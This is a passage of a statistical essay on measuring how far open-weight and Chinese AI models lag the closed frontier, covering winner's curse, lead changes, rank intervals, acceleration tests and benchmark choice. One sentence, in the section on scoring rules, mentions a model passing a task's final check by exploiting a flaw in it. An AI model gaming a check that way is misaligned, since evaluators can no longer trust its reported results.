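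We can't get a proper confidence interval by treating the daily gaps as hundreds of separate measurements, because two consecutive days usually involve the same two models, with the second gap one day longer. The amount of independent information depends mainly on the number of record-setting releases, which is far smaller than the number of days. A paired bootstrap could show how errors in the scores affect the average gap, as long as each refit repeated the whole daily calculation.

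We also can't conclude that Chinese developers are further behind than open-weight ones just because the measured lag is seven months for Chinese models and four for open-weight models. Epoch notes that nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the two comparisons largely involve the same models. The studies also cover different periods, and one uses a more lenient rule than the other. A tolerance of 1 point shortens the lag by about 0.8 months when scores rise by 15 points a year, while the 5% rule shortens it by about two months. Applying the 1-point rule to the open-weight models in the May table gives an average lag of about six and a half months for January to May 2026, close to the seven months that Epoch found for China.

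## Records, first crossings and changes in the pace of progress

The list of record-holders, which catch-up rules treat as fixed, is also uncertain. In Epoch AI's May table, Gemini 3.1 Pro took the lead on February 19, 2026, with a score of 156.63. In the July table, its score is 155.07, which is lower than that of GPT-5.3 Codex, a model from two weeks earlier, so by that table Gemini 3.1 Pro never held the record.

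### Why record scores tend to be too high

Suppose two models both have a true score of 150, and each one's measured score is equally likely to be 2 points too high or 2 points too low. In three of the four possible combinations, at least one model scores 152. The higher of the two scores is therefore 151 on average, although neither model's estimate is biased. The highest of several scores tends to have an upward error, which statisticians call the winner's curse.

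The bias grows with the number of contenders. The table assumes equally capable models and independent, bell-shaped errors with a standard error of 2 points:

| Number of models | Average error of the highest score | Equivalent at 15 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 points | 0.9 months |
| 5 | 2.3 points | 1.9 months |
| 10 | 3.1 points | 2.5 months |
| 20 | 3.7 points | 3.0 months |

If ten models all have a true score of 150, measurement error will put the highest estimate at about 153. If that estimate is reported as AI reaching 153, the report will be about two and a half months early.

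Only independent errors have this effect, because an error in the scale itself moves all ten scores together and doesn't change which is highest. A standard error of 1 point, which may be more accurate for recent models on Epoch's current index, would halve the figures in the table.

The date of a first crossing is less biased when models are released one at a time. Suppose a new model comes out every month, each 1.25 points better than the last, again with a standard error of 2 points. The first model whose score crosses a given level has an average error of about +1.8 points, but it crosses only about 0.6 months before the first model that is truly above the level. An upward error can bring the crossing forward, but a downward error can delay it until a later release. The 2.5-month figure applies when many models of about the same strength compete for the record.

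If the number of contenders and the noise stay constant, every record is too high by about the same amount, so the slope of the frontier is unaffected. If the number of equally strong contenders grew from five to twenty over two years, this upward bias would rise by 1.4 points. That would add 0.7 points a year to the apparent pace, or about 5% of a pace of 15 points a year.

The best remedy is to retest the winner on questions that weren't used to select it. Winners' scores will drop on average, though an individual score may rise. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 1.56 points between the May and July editions, but GPT-5.5 Pro, which held the record in both, gained 1.94.

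### How many of the 17 lead changes were real

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year. The second-longest lead in Epoch's July study, held by o1, lasted a little over three months. After Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead changed 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

These are changes between models, often from the same company. Of the last six changes, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, only two moved the lead between companies, to Google in November 2025 and back to OpenAI in December.

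To estimate which changes would hold up in a paired comparison, the last column again assumes a standard error of 1.5 points for the difference between two models:

| New leader | Release date | Lead over previous record | Share of refits in which it wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | October 7, 2025 | 0.48 points | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | 2.95 points | 98% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 11, 2025 | 1.29 points | 81% |
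| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 5, 2026 | 1.13 points | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 5, 2026 | 2.06 points | 92% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 23, 2026 | 3.38 points | 99% |

Two of the six new leaders win at least 95% of the refits. If the standard error were 1 point, three would, and if it were 2 points, only GPT-5.5 Pro would. GPT-5.5 Pro is 11.3 points above GPT-5, so the overall climb is not in doubt, but we can't say with confidence which model was ahead in most of the weeks between them.

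Even the 95% threshold is more lenient here than it sounds, because a lead change is listed only if the newer model has the higher estimate. When two models are truly equal, that happens half the time, so about one in ten of the listed changes between equal models would pass the test by chance.

We could instead count a new leader only when it is clearly better than the last clear leader. Starting from GPT-5, the lead then changes three times instead of six, to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro. GPT-5 leads for 103 days and Gemini 3 Pro for 107, both about as long as o1 did. A small change in the scores could alter this count too, because GPT-5.3 Codex misses the threshold by only 0.05 points.

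It is more certain that GPT-4 led for a long time, because a stricter rule for when a new model takes the lead could only lengthen that period. In Epoch's October 2025 data, GPT-4 scored about 126 and Claude 3 Opus scored 126.79. If the rule had required a clear win, GPT-4 might have kept the lead until May or June 2024, when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out.

New data can also reverse the order of two models. In the edition that Epoch AI used for models up to December 2025, GPT-5.2 was 1.96 points behind Gemini 3 Pro. By July it was 0.32 points ahead. A count of lead changes should therefore include the date of the edition it came from. A count of 17 could easily have been 16 or 18.

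### Intervals for ranks

Ranks are often much less certain than scores. Harvey Goldstein and David Spiegelhalter made this point in 1996 about league tables of schools and hospitals, where many institutions had results too close together to rank reliably. One way to express the uncertainty is to rank all the models within each refit and report the range of ranks each one receives.

Magne Mogstad and co-authors later developed a method based on differences between pairs. For each model, we count how many others are significantly better and how many are significantly worse. In a group of five, a model with two others significantly better and none significantly worse could be third, fourth or fifth.

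We can try this on five of the strongest models in Epoch's July table, again with a standard error of 1.5 points for every difference. Two models then differ significantly at the 95% level if they are more than 2.9 points apart:

| Model | Score | Rank by score | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.29 | 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 161.00 | 2 | 1 to 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.63 | 3 | 1 to 5 |
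| Claude Opus 4.8 | 158.27 | 4 | 2 to 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.91 | 5 | 3 to 5 |

These ranges are still too narrow for 95% confidence in all of them at once. Five models form ten pairs, and each pair adds a chance of finding a false difference. Correcting for this raises the threshold for telling two models apart to about 4.1 points. The whole group spans only 3.4 points, so any of the five could then have any rank. Using one standard error for every pair is also a simplification, since closely related models such as GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro probably share more of their errors.

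The probability that a given model is the best would be more useful for most purposes. With the same standard error, Claude Fable 5 would beat GPT-5.5 Pro in about 42% of refits, so calling GPT-5.5 Pro "the leading model" would leave out this uncertainty. Epoch AI's Bayesian index could make such probabilities easier to calculate. In a November 2026 notice in *Our latest work*, Epoch presents direct comparison between models as one of the index's advantages.

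### Detecting a change of pace

A change of pace is harder to establish than a change of lead, because it is a difference between two slopes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* looks for a change of pace by fitting two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, estimating the breakpoint's date and both slopes from the data. It counts an acceleration as detected if the second slope is at least twice the first.

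On the real data, the best breakpoint was in April 2024. The slope was 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after it, a ratio of 1.95. That is just under the researchers' threshold for an acceleration, so their method did not detect one. Epoch AI later extended the ECI back to December 2021 and reported a similar result, with the pace rising from about 8 points a year to about 15.

The researchers also tested the method on synthetic data for which they knew the right answer. They generated models and benchmarks along chosen trends, added noise, and hid most of the scores, since most are missing from real data too. When noise was moderate and the pace of progress doubled for all models, the method detected the change within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect, and raising it from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long.

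They then ran the method on data with no acceleration, and it falsely detected one in 38% of cases on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the period observed. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a detection would multiply the odds of one by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6. That would raise a prior probability of 20% to about 40%. The researchers recommend using the method to flag cases for further investigation, alongside other evidence.

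So many false alarms probably have two causes. The fit searches for the date at which the data bend most, so it tends to pick a date where noise looks like a bend. The slope after a recent breakpoint is also estimated from very few records. If a new record comes every seven weeks and records scatter by 1 ECI point around the line, the 95% interval for the slope is about ±10 points a year after three records. After eight records, which takes almost a year, it is about ±2. A slope that uncertain will often appear to have doubled when it hasn't. Such errors probably also explain some of the fast detections, since a doubling of pace took about as long to detect as an eightfold increase.

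Epoch AI also points out that the test assumes a single breakpoint, while a real acceleration might be gradual. If the pace rises slowly over two years, the fit will still return a date, even if nothing in particular happened then.

### Doubling times depend on the starting year

METR's estimates of the pace also depend on where the data begin. In January 2026, it published doubling times of 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The differences look more dramatic when we convert them into growth over a year:

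| Start of the data | Doubling time | Growth in a year | A 5-hour horizon one year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 18 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 34 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 86 hours |

All three estimates can be correct, because each is an average over a different period. We would expect this pattern if progress had sped up. But starting later leaves fewer models to fit, which makes the doubling time less certain. Someone who chooses the starting year after looking at the chart can also pick the steepest stretch, which is the winner's curse applied to periods instead of models.

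The Rosetta Stone results have the same sensitivity. The main analysis leaves out data from before 2023 because so few models from those years have scores. Including those data lowers the pace from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year, or from about 13 to 10 ECI points a year. The 95% interval for the longer period is 0.37 to 0.46, which barely overlaps with the main analysis's 0.45 to 0.67. Each interval covers the uncertainty in the slope of a straight line fitted to one period, but not the uncertainty from the choice of period. Including the earlier data also lowers the estimated acceleration from 1.95 times to about 1.7 times and moves the breakpoint to mid-2024.

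Choosing a period for a forecast means judging whether the faster pace will last. The recent slope is better for dating a gap that exists today, because it describes the months over which the gap opened.

### Stronger evidence for an acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a more demanding test than fitting a breakpoint. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to early data, from a straight line to a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, and checked how well each predicted the scores of later models. It then repeated the process, adding one observation each time. A curve that bends to follow noise will usually predict badly, so this test is less prone to false alarms.

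Three of the four measures tested gave strong evidence of an acceleration: the ECI, METR's time horizon (on a logarithmic scale) and an index of mathematics tests. On these three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure, so the researchers say they can't give a precise growth rate.

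The fourth measure, an index based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Models in WeirdML get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused their training on such conditions. The WeirdML results also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis may have been too weak to detect a change.

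The jump could explain why the breakpoint in the ECI data is in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. Two connected lines can't reproduce a sudden jump, so the closest fit starts rising faster before the jump, which moves the breakpoint earlier.

The frontier is usually measured by fitting a line to record-setting models, which gives more weight to periods with many records, so more frequent releases can look like faster progress. The researchers repeated the analysis with the frontier interpolated day by day, and again with all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. Choosing models by name instead of by score also removes most of the winner's curse. The main conclusions stayed the same in both cases.

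Together, these results make an acceleration around 2024 very likely, at least in programming and mathematics. The results are not fully independent, because the ECI uses some of the same mathematics benchmarks as the mathematics index. The researchers warn that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check automatically.

Claims about a further acceleration in 2026 are harder to check. METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which included unreleased models, used the company's own version of the ECI, according to a summary by Globaia. The newest models strongly affect the slope of the trend line because they are at its end, and outsiders can't test them.

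### Did the open–closed gap grow from three months to four?

In its May 2026 study, Epoch AI described the four-month lag of open-weight models as "slightly larger" than the three months it had found in October 2025. The two studies differ in more than their dates:

| | October 2025 study | May 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2023 to October 2025 | January 1 to May 28, 2026 |
| Average over | ECI levels | days |
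| Average lag | 3.5 months (headline: 3) | 4 months |
| 90% interval for the lag | 1.1 to 5.3 months | none published |
| Average score gap | 7 points | 8 points |
| 90% interval for the score gap | 0 to 14 points | 7 to 11 points |

The headline figure in the October study is three months, but Epoch AI gives the calculated average as 3.5 months. If the May average was between 3.5 and 4.5 months before rounding, the increase was between zero and one month.

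Both studies used a significance test to decide when an open-weight model had caught up, but they averaged the results differently. In October, Epoch measured the time between the two frontiers at each ECI level and averaged over levels, so a closed model that raises the frontier by 4 points counts four times as much as one that raises it by 1 point, however long each leads. In May, Epoch averaged over days, so a model that leads for 60 days counts twice as much as one that leads for 30. The October method also leaves out levels that no open-weight model had reached yet, which tends to remove the newest unfinished gaps. These differences could shift the average even if the underlying lag stayed the same.

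The October interval alone is too wide to show whether a change of this size occurred. If we treat four months as exact, the change since the earlier period could be anything from a decrease of 1.3 months to an increase of 2.9. The interval implies a standard error of about 1.3 months. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true one-month change at the 95% level, we would need a standard error of about 0.36 months on the difference. Even if the May figure were known exactly, that would take roughly thirteen times as much independent evidence as the October study had. The score gaps are also inconclusive, since 8 points is well inside the October interval of 0 to 14.

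The lag also varied widely within the earlier period. Open-weight models took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, even if DeepSeek-V2's score of 125 is treated as matching GPT-4's 126. In the summer of 2024, Epoch rated Llama 3.1-405B on par with the best closed model, so for some weeks there was no lag. The May study covers less than five months, during which only four open-weight models held the open record. The lag over such a short period could easily differ from the long-run average by a month without any change in the trend.

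Missing scores also affected the comparison. Epoch warned in October that the latest gap probably looked too large, because it lacked enough results for recent open-weight models such as gpt-oss-120b. The warning was right. The July 2025 version of Qwen3-235B, which had no score in the October data, scores 145.81 in the May table, above the 142.19 of DeepSeek-R1's May 2025 version. With that score, the gap in points at the end of the October study would have been smaller. Adding gpt-oss-120b would not have reduced the gap, since it scores only 140.79 in the May table.

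A fair test would use the same rule, kind of average and edition of the index for both periods. It would calculate the change in lag within each refit and account for the small number of releases in each period. Until someone runs such a test, the two studies are compatible with a lag that grew, shrank or stayed the same.

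## Errors that the published interval does not include

When DeepSeek V4 Pro came out, it was about two months behind the leading American models on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, and about eight months behind on CAISI's. CAISI had committed to its suite in advance, so it couldn't pick benchmarks by their results, and two of its nine benchmarks were not public. The ± 28 points on V4 Pro's CAISI score correspond to about half a month in either direction. Changing the benchmarks changed the estimated gap by six months, about twelve times as much.

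If CAISI had asked V4 Pro ten times as many questions of the same kinds, the error bar would have shrunk, but the six-month disagreement would have remained.

### What more questions can and can't fix

Suppose an index score is an average over k benchmarks with q questions each. A model's result on one benchmark can differ from its overall capability for two reasons. The model answers only a limited number of questions, and it may be unusually good or bad at that benchmark's subject. Let σ be the standard deviation of the error from a single question, and let τ be the standard deviation of the differences between benchmarks that would remain even with unlimited questions. If all these errors are independent, then:

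```
variance of the index score = σ² / (k × q) + τ² / k
```

More questions per benchmark reduce only the first term. In an invented example on the CAISI scale, an evaluator uses nine benchmarks, the error from the questions on each one is 40 points, and τ is 90 points:

| Design | Error from questions | Error from benchmarks | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine benchmarks | 13 points | 30 points | 33 points |
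| Ten times as many questions on each | 4 points | 30 points | 30 points |
| Eighteen benchmarks of the original size | 9 points | 21 points | 23 points |

In the first row, a 95% interval that counted only the questions would be ± 26 points, while the full interval would be ± 64. CAISI doesn't explain in its appendix how it calculated its ± 28. The usual error for a one-parameter logistic model leaves out the second term, because it treats tasks as independent once we know the model's capability and each task's difficulty.

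*Is the gap between open and closed models growing* reports that WeirdML's 95% intervals come from a bootstrap over repeated runs, typically five on each of 19 tasks. The intervals therefore don't include error from the choice of tasks. More runs would narrow them, but a different set of 19 tasks could still give a different average.

Adding benchmarks reduces the error in the average only when the benchmarks' errors differ. If every benchmark in a suite favours the same models, averaging more of them does not reduce that bias.

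### Where the two-month and eight-month results come from

Opus 4.6 is one of the models that V4 Pro matched on DeepSeek's data. In CAISI's results, V4 Pro matches it on some benchmarks and trails far behind on others:

| Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | 46% | 63% | −17 |
| PortBench | 44% | 60% | −16 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | −14 |
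| SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 79% | −5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 90% | 91% | −1 |
| PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | +1 |
| FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | +2 |
| SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | +2 |
| OTIS problems | 97% | 92% | +5 |

The two models score about the same on the last six benchmarks, averaging 88% and 87%. V4 Pro trails by 14 to 17 points on the other three, none of which appeared in DeepSeek's report. The ARC-AGI-2 set and PortBench, in which a model must rewrite command-line tools in another programming language, are not public. The third, CTF-Archive-Diamond, is a public set of hacking challenges that CAISI assembled.

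The developer's choice of which benchmarks to report could explain part of the disagreement. Suppose a model's lag varies between benchmarks with a standard deviation of three months, and its developer reports only the better half. If the lags follow a bell curve, the better half is on average 0.8 standard deviations better than the full set, so the model would look 2.4 months closer to the frontier even if every reported score were accurate. This is only an illustration, because nobody outside DeepSeek knows how it chose its benchmarks.

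Contamination may also raise a model's score without making the model more capable. A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers are in the model's training data. Developers can also train on tasks that closely resemble a well-known test. V4 Pro's weak results on the non-public sets fit both explanations. It trails GPT-5.5 by 7 points on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and by 34 on PortBench, which is not. The two benchmarks seem comparable because both test software engineering.

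But GPT-5.4 mini, a closed American model, shows almost the same drop, from 73% on SWE-Bench Verified to 41% on PortBench. PortBench may separate the strongest models from the rest better than SWE-Bench Verified does. Three of the benchmarks on which V4 Pro keeps up are mathematics competitions close to saturation, where a large difference in capability would barely show. So the results are good evidence that the two-month figure is too short, but weak evidence that contamination is the reason.

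Similarly, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7, which was two months older, and the newer Opus 4.8. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored significantly below Opus 4.6 on PortBench, even though Opus 4.6 was four months older.

### Public and private benchmarks

The same split appears across a larger set of tests. An analysis of 17 benchmarks, with data mostly from Epoch's benchmarking hub, measured how long open-weight models took to reach score levels that closed models had already reached. The lag was roughly 4 to 6 months on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones. Each trend has a 90% bootstrap band. The band around the public trend describes the scatter among public results, so it does not include the four-month difference between the two groups.

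The analysts suspect that developers of open-weight models fail to remove all benchmark data from their training sets, train for the tests, or do both. They also point out several reasons why the private figure could be too high:

- People who run private benchmarks often use outside hosting companies that promise not to keep the questions. These hosts sometimes run open-weight models with subtle faults that lower their scores.
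- Some of the "private" tests were partly exposed to closed developers. OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, and ARC Prize has to send its semi-private tasks to closed models through the developers' own servers. If this raised the closed models' scores, they crossed the score levels too early.
- All three benchmarks in the "reasoning" category, which has the longest lag, are private. The lag could come from the subject, the secrecy or both.

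Hosting faults are unlikely to explain V4 Pro's eight-month gap. CAISI ran the model on cloud servers it set up itself, with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA Diamond. It made similar checks for GLM-5.2. These checks make a general fault unlikely, but they don't rule out problems on longer tasks in which the model uses tools.

The public figure has weaknesses too, because developers reported many of the scores on older public benchmarks themselves, using different prompts and settings. Even so, the four-month difference between public and private tests is as large as Epoch's estimate of the open–closed lag in May.

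### The lag depends on the subject

CAISI puts GLM-5.2's lag at six months overall and four months in cybersecurity. The two lags come from separate fits, so a score on the cyber chart can't be compared directly with a score on the overall chart, although the lags themselves can be compared.

Britain's AI Security Institute, AISI, also tested GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on cybersecurity. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), they perform like closed models released "4 to 7 months" earlier. This looks like a confidence interval, but AISI got it by putting together results from two kinds of test:

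| | 70 narrow tasks | Cyber ranges |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | level with Opus 4.6, 4 months older | level with Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | level with Opus 4.5, 5 months older | below Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

Each narrow task tests a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a web application. The ranges are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. The one AISI describes in detail has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has only a few. It also notes that a model may get stuck on them because it can't sustain a long plan rather than because it lacks hacking skill.

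Neither test of GLM-5.2 gave a lag of five and a half months, so the midpoint of "4 to 7 months" is not a best estimate for it. The range doesn't fully cover V4 Pro either. V4 Pro's lag on the cyber ranges is at least seven months, because it fell short of Sonnet 4.5 there, and Sonnet 4.5 was not among the best closed models in cybersecurity when it came out.

People can read even the same chart differently. AISI puts V4 Pro's results on the narrow tasks level with Opus 4.5's, while Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, places them between those of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Import AI's reading would mean a lag of anywhere from 5.0 to 8.5 months.

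In October 2026, Epoch published its own estimate for cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 at the level the closed frontier had reached six to seven months earlier on Epoch's Cyber ECI. Epoch had built an earlier version of this index to study Claude Mythos Preview, combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks using a modified form of its method for domain-specific indices. Most of those benchmarks measured how well a model can write an exploit, which is code that uses a known weakness, so the earlier version covered the discovery of new weaknesses less well.

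AISI's estimate of a four-month lag for GLM-5.2 and Epoch's estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 differ in the model, the tests and the way of matching models, so together they don't show that open-weight models fell further behind over the summer. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, reported that K3 performed "significantly below" the newest models with strong cyber abilities, but its headline finding did not give a lag in months.

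### Scoring rules, prompts and budgets

The scoring rule can also change a result, even when the tasks stay the same. METR published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on the rule: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The highest is at least 4.6 doublings above the lowest, or about 18 months of progress at four months per doubling. That gap is larger than the widest METR interval for the Claude models discussed earlier, which covered 3.6 doublings.

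Whoever writes a scoring rule has to decide, for example, whether a run counts as a success when the model passes the final check by exploiting a flaw in it. More runs won't settle this, because it is a question about what the measure should mean. The two higher figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are also far beyond METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurement.

The number of tokens a model may read and produce during a task also affects its measured time horizon. In a Lyptus Research study of cyber tasks, described by The Decoder, GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens per task and 10.5 hours with ten million. The increase is 1.8 doublings, or about 10 months at the study's doubling time of 5.7 months. The study also put open models 5.7 months behind closed ones, so the larger token budget changed one model's result by more than that gap.

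A larger token budget changes the lag between open-weight and closed models only if it helps one group more than the other. AISI checked this for its narrow tasks by raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and using its full set of 96 tasks. The open-weight models still matched the same closed models. Checks like this deserve more weight than a narrow interval from a single setup.

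Prompts can also have a large effect. CAISI ran its mathematics benchmarks with a prompt that Z.ai recommends for GLM-5.2, and found scores were 5–10% lower without it. The standard errors on GLM-5.2's three mathematics scores are only 0.8 to 1.4 points. AISI, which didn't tune its setup for open-weight models, says it probably underestimates them slightly.

An evaluator's choices of prompts, tools and token limits distort a comparison most when they differ between the two sides. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of these choices. If we compared CAISI's score for an open-weight model with a closed developer's own figure, we would add this difference to the measured gap between the models.

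### Missing models and revised scores

Epoch AI's (2026) May table has no ECI for V4 Pro, so the four-month estimate does not account for it. V4 Pro came out on April 24, with 35 of the study's 148 days left. If it had matched the closed frontier, the lag on those days would have dropped from an assumed five months or so to zero, and the average would have fallen by just over a month. CAISI's results make such a strong performance unlikely, so the true effect is probably much smaller.

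Missing scores can also affect part of an index. CAISI tested V4 Pro on only some of the CTF-Archive-Diamond challenges and estimated the rest with its statistical model. The resulting score of 32% is one of the few in the July report without an error bar, although an estimate from a subset should be less certain than a full result.

Unreleased closed models make the gap between developers look smaller than it is. The Interconnects newsletter article *GLM-5.3* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic probably have far better internal models than Z.ai and Moonshot AI, but take months to release them. Chinese developers can use those months to improve their benchmark scores.

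Released closed models can also differ from the ones an evaluator tests. For its July capability results, CAISI used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with some safeguards switched off, so they would refuse fewer tasks. This is the right setup for measuring what the models can do, but the practical gap in cybersecurity may be smaller for ordinary customers, who still get those refusals.

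The lag also depends on which open-weight models we count. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days and Amazon Ergo 177 days behind the closed frontier on December 3. Because release dates are exact, we can state a lag to the day even when the scores used to calculate it are inexact.

Someone who wants to run a model on their own hardware may have to accept a longer lag. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covers a report by Mozilla, which advocates open models. Mozilla found that the best open-weight model was three points behind the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis index. The gap was 10 points for the best one that fits on a single server and 23 points for the best one that fits on a single graphics chip.

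Finally, revised scores can change the gap between two models. Between Epoch's May and July editions, the difference between GPT-5.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro grew by 3.5 points, equivalent to nearly three months of progress at 15 points a year. Older models' scores change too. For example, o3-mini scored just over 140 in the edition Epoch AI used in October 2025 and 141.63 in the May edition.

The May intervals for GPT-5.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro included both models' July scores. But the intervals in the September edition are much narrower. GPT-5.5 Pro's July score was 1.9 points higher than its May score, so it would have fallen outside a May interval as narrow as Kimi K2.6's in September, which was 1.6 points either side.

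Comparing scores from different editions of the index makes revisions look like progress. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. That is 14.7 points above GPT-5.5 Pro's score in the May edition, but 12.3 points above its score in the September edition. The choice of edition changes the apparent rise by 2.4 points, or about two months of progress.

### One number for many abilities

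Under CAISI's formula, Opus 4.6's 199-point lead over V4 Pro should give it about three times V4 Pro's odds of success on each task. Apart from noise, it should therefore lead on all nine benchmarks, but it leads on only five. V4 Pro's leads on the other four are small, and luck could explain some of them, but the pattern suggests that V4 Pro is relatively strong in mathematics and weak at abstract reasoning and hacking. Its score of 800 is a compromise between these results.

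The estimated lag depends on how the domains are weighted. CAISI weights them equally, so ARC-AGI-2, the only test of abstract reasoning, counts as much as three mathematics competitions combined. A software company and a school might reasonably choose different weights and get different lags, even with perfect data.

In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) objects to treating the gap as a single distance. He notes that open-weight models are very far behind on a few unusual benchmarks, such as WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, and unexpectedly strong on many others. He also thinks the industry changes what it tests every 12 to 18 months, as developers move from chat and mathematics to programming and then to specialised office work. Open-weight models can therefore catch up on an index of last year's tasks while closed developers pull ahead on new tasks that the index doesn't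 yet include.

Lambert doesn't dismiss benchmark scores. He considers the leading Chinese models genuinely strong, though he presumes that their developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American companies do. A single index is still a reasonable summary if most abilities rise together. But its interval only measures uncertainty in that summary, and it can be narrow even when the underlying abilities are uneven.

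### Which errors a wider interval could include

Some of these errors have a likely direction, while others could make the open–closed gap look either larger or smaller:

| Source of error | Likely effect on the measured gap | How an evaluator could deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of open models choose the benchmarks | too small | fix the suite in advance |
| Contamination, mainly in open models | too small | report private tests separately |
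| Unreleased closed models | too small, if we want the gap in development | state that the gap covers released models |
| Faulty hosting or poor prompts for open models | too large | repeat the tests with other hosts and prompts |
| Open models without scores | too large or unchanged | calculate the lag for a range of plausible scores |
| Scoring rule and token budget | either | publish a result for each reasonable choice |
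| Revised scores | either | measure how far scores moved in past editions |
| Choice of benchmarks and domains | either | resample whole benchmarks |

The last two errors are the easiest to include in an interval. Epoch's May bootstrap resamples individual scores. We could instead resample whole benchmarks, keeping or dropping all the models' scores on each one together. Each refit would then imitate a slightly different index. If the suite contains both public and private tests, we could resample each group separately to keep the mix the same.

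CAISI's results for V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 show how much the choice of domains could matter. As a simple stand-in for the index, we can average the differences in percentage points within each domain and then across domains. Opus 4.6 leads by 14 points in cybersecurity, 10.5 in software engineering and 17 in abstract reasoning, and trails by 0.5 in natural sciences and 2.7 in mathematics. Its average lead is 7.7 points. Leaving out abstract reasoning reduces the lead to 5.3 points, and leaving out mathematics raises it to 10.3.

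Repeatedly resampling the five domains with replacement gives the average lead a standard error of 3.5 points and a rough 95% interval of 1 to 15 points. A bootstrap understates the error with only five domains, and the standard small-sample correction widens the interval to about −3 to 19. But on the CAISI scale, the lead is 199 ± 39 points if the errors are independent, which is far from zero.

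CAISI's interval reflects how precisely it measured the models on these five domains, where Opus 4.6 is clearly ahead on average. The wider interval describes what we could expect from five other domains, and the evidence that Opus 4.6 would lead on those is much weaker. Even the wider interval treats CAISI's domains as a random sample of the work people want AI to do, but CAISI chose them deliberately. Resampling also can't remove a bias that affects every benchmark in the suite.

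## Wording a claim about dates and gaps

### How a range becomes a single number

AISI put the cybersecurity lag of leading open-weight models at four to seven months. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* gives the full range and AISI's caveats in the text, but only the lower end in the headline. That figure came from GLM-5.2 on the kind of test AISI trusted more, so it is a defensible choice if a headline has room for only one number. But "four to seven" is only one word longer than "just four", and Barry fitted both the range and the subject into a nine-word title for Epoch's later estimate.

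Other outlets did not say which capability AISI had tested. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* presents AISI's range as a finding about Chinese AI in general, although AISI had tested only cybersecurity and warned against drawing inferences about other capabilities. NDTV also quotes a technology executive who said, "What took 10 months now takes four." He compared the top of AISI's earlier range, which was six to ten months, with the bottom of the new one, which gives a drop of six months. Comparing bottom with bottom or top with top gives a drop of two or three months.

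*Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in*, a Swedish article in Dagens PS, reports that the gap has shrunk to about four months "in some cases". Its headline leaves out those words and puts China's AI developers four months behind.

Editors are more likely to keep the range and the subject if both are in the same sentence as the number, because a qualification in a separate, later sentence is easy to cut.

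### From two scores to a finished sentence

A careful claim about a gap takes six steps:

1. Name the index and its edition.
2. State the catch-up rule.
3. Calculate an interval for the difference between the models, from paired refits if possible.
4. Convert the difference to months, including the error in the slope.
5. Repeat the calculation on other test suites and include the spread.
6. Round to the precision that remains.

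Suppose a closed model called Alder and an open-weight model called Birch both came out on October 15, 2026. Alder leads the closed models and lies exactly on their trend line. The numbers in this example are invented, and all intervals are 95% confidence intervals.

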